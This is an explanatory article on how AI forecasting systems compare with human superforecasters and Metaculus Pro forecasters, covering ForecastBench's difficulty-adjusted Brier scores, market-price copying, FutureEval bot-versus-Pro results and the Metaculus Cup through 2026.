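Live tests avoid the leaks that cast doubt on backtests. Since 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus have both run live tests with far more questions than the 23 that GPT-4 answered in 2023. In both sets of tests, the best AI systems trailed top human forecasters in 2025 and were roughly level with them by the summer of 2026.

### How ForecastBench compares forecasters

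The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives language models 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from data series such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Metaculus. One market question asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The institute gives the two halves equal weight.

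The human forecasts are much older than most of the models' forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and have not taken part since. Newer models have answered different questions, which may have been easier or harder, so their average Brier scores can't be compared directly with the superforecasters'.

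The institute therefore adjusts the scores for difficulty. For a market question, it measures difficulty by how wrong the market itself was. If f is the forecast, m the market price on the day forecasts are due and o the outcome, the adjusted score is

(f − o)² − (m − o)²

A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters averaged a score of 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, and the market price averaged a score of 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017.

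Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. A question counts as hard if forecasters who do well on other questions do badly on it. The benchmark then adds an average difficulty back so that the published figure looks like an ordinary Brier score.

### GPT-4's score on ForecastBench

In October 2025 the institute published new results in Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

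| Forecaster | Difficulty-adjusted Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.101 |
| Superforecasters | 0.081 |

GPT-4's 0.131 looks much better than the 0.20 it scored in the 2023 tournament, but it had more help this time, almost certainly including recent market prices. The institute keeps two leaderboards. On the Baseline leaderboard, models work alone and don't see market prices. On the Tournament leaderboard, developers may add any software they like, and the prompt for each market question includes a recent market price. Bastani and colleagues don't say which leaderboard GPT-4's score came from, but they say most of their results come from the Tournament leaderboard, and they compare that score directly with GPT-4.5's Tournament score.

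GPT-4.5 mostly copied the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it matched them exactly. Copying the market is a sensible way to get a good score, but that score is weak evidence of how well the model can forecast.

Dominus worked out how much the prices help by comparing the institute's model runs on the same questions with and without them. The comparison uses the Brier Index, which converts a Brier score B to 100 × (1 − √B), so perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. On market questions, the models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Without a price or any news, they barely beat the 50% baseline, much like GPT-4 in 2023.

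Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' scores were improving by 0.016 a year. If that continued, models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

### The claim of parity with superforecasters

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reported that several systems on the Tournament leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

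Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news about them and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and sets a final probability. On market questions alone, the system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the claim a week later in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection was that the institute had compared human forecasts from July 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. It also said that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. In an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company said that the superforecasters had worked under severe time pressure, with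 an average of about eight per question, compared with at least 16 for even a basic client job.

Good Judgment has an interest in people continuing to pay for human forecasts, but the institute had already conceded much of this. It warned in its announcement that the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It added that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which suggests parity more than an AI lead.

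The newer systems and the superforecasters never answered the same questions, so the result depends on the difficulty adjustment. The adjustment could favor one side if, for example, it is easier to beat the market on questions where the price is near 50%. Dominus found that this is true for the average forecaster, but that correcting for it would change the superforecasters' score by less than 0.001. The age of the human forecasts isn't a problem in itself, since the superforecasters' record against the 2024 market prices is still valid.

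The point about teamwork is stronger, because the July results show at most parity with superforecasters who worked quickly and mostly on their own. Nobody has tested Cassi's system on ForecastBench against a team of superforecasters with time to argue and update their forecasts.

Good Judgment also complained that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were copying market prices. Dominus's analysis, published in August, suggests that most entries would have done at least as well by copying them. Copying the price in the prompt would score about 70.9 on the Brier Index for market questions, and three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored that or lower. Copying the newer price from the day the forecasts were due would score 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so copying alone explains neither result.

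It is less certain that either of them can beat the market. Dominus tested 527 entries, and after a correction for running that many tests, none had a significant lead over the market price. Cassi's system (p = .004) and the superforecasters (p = .017) each had a significant lead when tested on their own. Dominus considers it fair to single them out because others had named both before the analysis. This justification is sound for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had named because of its high score.

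By September 2026 the overall gap had almost disappeared. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gave Brier Index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special software. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, which is worse than the 0.081 from October 2025, even though the superforecasters' forecasts have not changed. The published scores include the average difficulty of the current questions, so they change as new questions resolve. Only scores from the same date are comparable.

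The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford reported that the institute was gathering more human forecasts. If people and current systems answer the same questions, the comparison will no longer rely on the extrapolation. Good Judgment expects the new round to have the same flaw as the old one if the superforecasters again work alone.

### Bots against Pro forecasters

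Metaculus has compared AI systems with people since 2024 in a series of tournaments now called FutureEval. Developers enter forecasting systems, called bots, and Metaculus pays ten top forecasters, called Pros, to answer some of the same questions. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts.

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and combined their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It combined the Pros' forecasts in the same way. If Metaculus had picked the bots by their results on the 99 questions, the team would have included some that had merely been lucky on them.

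The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If the bots gave the outcome 60% and the Pros gave it 75%, the score is about −22. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a positive score means the bots did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
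|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The figures in the first five rows come from Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer score and reports p = .935 for the difference between the teams. The interval in the last row is derived from that p-value.

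A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did (41% instead of 50%, for example). At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. The jump between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026 is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The summer interval is wide enough that either team could be somewhat better, but it excludes a Pro lead as large as in any of the first four seasons.

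In spring, the Pros still beat the bots on 64% of the 99 questions, which the average doesn't show. Two equally good teams would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. The bots made up for it with larger margins when they won. On the yes-or-no questions, the only kind in the 2023 study, the bot team scored −2.51, compared with −14.8 a year earlier. It did better than the Pros on the numeric questions, though there were only 21.

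Individual Pros also did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The bot team did better than its members because it pooled their forecasts, as the human crowd did in 2023. On its own, spring's winning bot would have scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2.

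Larger teams did worse. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer tournament, the score fell from −0.26 to −12.08. The ensemble of 12 models in late 2023 had the same problem on a smaller scale.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the closest thing to a repeat of the 2023 experiment. It appears to have replaced the Quarterly Cup that GPT-4 entered, and it has much the same format. But its leaderboard ranks individuals, while the 2023 experiment compared GPT-4 with the crowd median.

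In the summer of 2025, a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549 entrants, the first bot to finish in the top ten. Ben Wilson, who runs Metaculus' comparisons of people and AI, urged caution in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). The contest had only 60 questions, most of the entrants were amateurs, and the scoring rewards covering many questions, which is easy for a bot but tiring for a person.

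How well a bot appears to do can depend a lot on which people it is compared with. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of Metaculus' own simple bots came 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 cup, which put it in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd against just the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

More elaborate bots did better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July that people took the first two places in the same cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. At the time, Metaculus' forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. On August 20, a bot named laertes was first, about 40 points ahead of the best human, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. These standings, from de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), were not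 final. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he still compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

He is right to be careful, because with about 50 questions, luck has a large effect on who finishes first, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th place by July. Five AI systems in the top ten is better evidence than one in first place, though systems that use similar models may all be lucky on the same questions. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing *The Economist*'s September report on the cup. The results against the Pros are much stronger evidence that AI forecasters equal top human performance than that they beat it.

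### What the newer systems have that GPT-4 lacked

In 2023 GPT-4 received a background text and gave one answer. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, runs several searches at once, including news searches and longer research by other AI models. It also takes and reads screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. It then forecasts several times and combines the answers. Metaculus reports this description from the bot's developer but doesn't claim that any one part explains the win.

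The models are also much better. Metaculus runs many models with the same prompt and the same simple software, so differences in their scores come mostly from the models. In these tests, GPT-5.1 scored roughly 16 points per question higher than GPT-4o, which was newer than the GPT-4 of 2023. Better software helped less in the fall 2025 tournament, where the top five bots beat a simple bot that used the same model by 5 to 11 points.

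Metaculus concludes that good software improves a bot's score about as much as nine months of progress in the models, with a range of roughly six to twelve months. The nine-month figure assumes that software adds 8 points, the middle of the range, and that the best models improve by about 0.9 points a month. The estimate is probably a little high, because the five best bots in any tournament are likely to owe part of their scores to luck.

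The nine-month figure also can't be applied to GPT-4 in 2023. Metaculus' simple bots already read current news and combine five forecasts, so the figure measures what more elaborate software adds to those basics. GPT-4 did neither, and its knowledge was so out of date that news alone might have helped it more than anything the best developers have added since.

One of Metaculus' simple bots came first in early 2025, and another came second a season later. In spring 2026, none of the simple bots reached the top ten, for the first time in the series. In November, Alexander estimated that specialized systems were about six months ahead of ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

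### Questions that are still hard

Nearly all these comparisons use questions about whether, when or how much something will happen. Decision makers often want a conditional forecast, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a new test.

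Both people and AI systems have found AI progress hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander points to many similar forecasts that were also too low.
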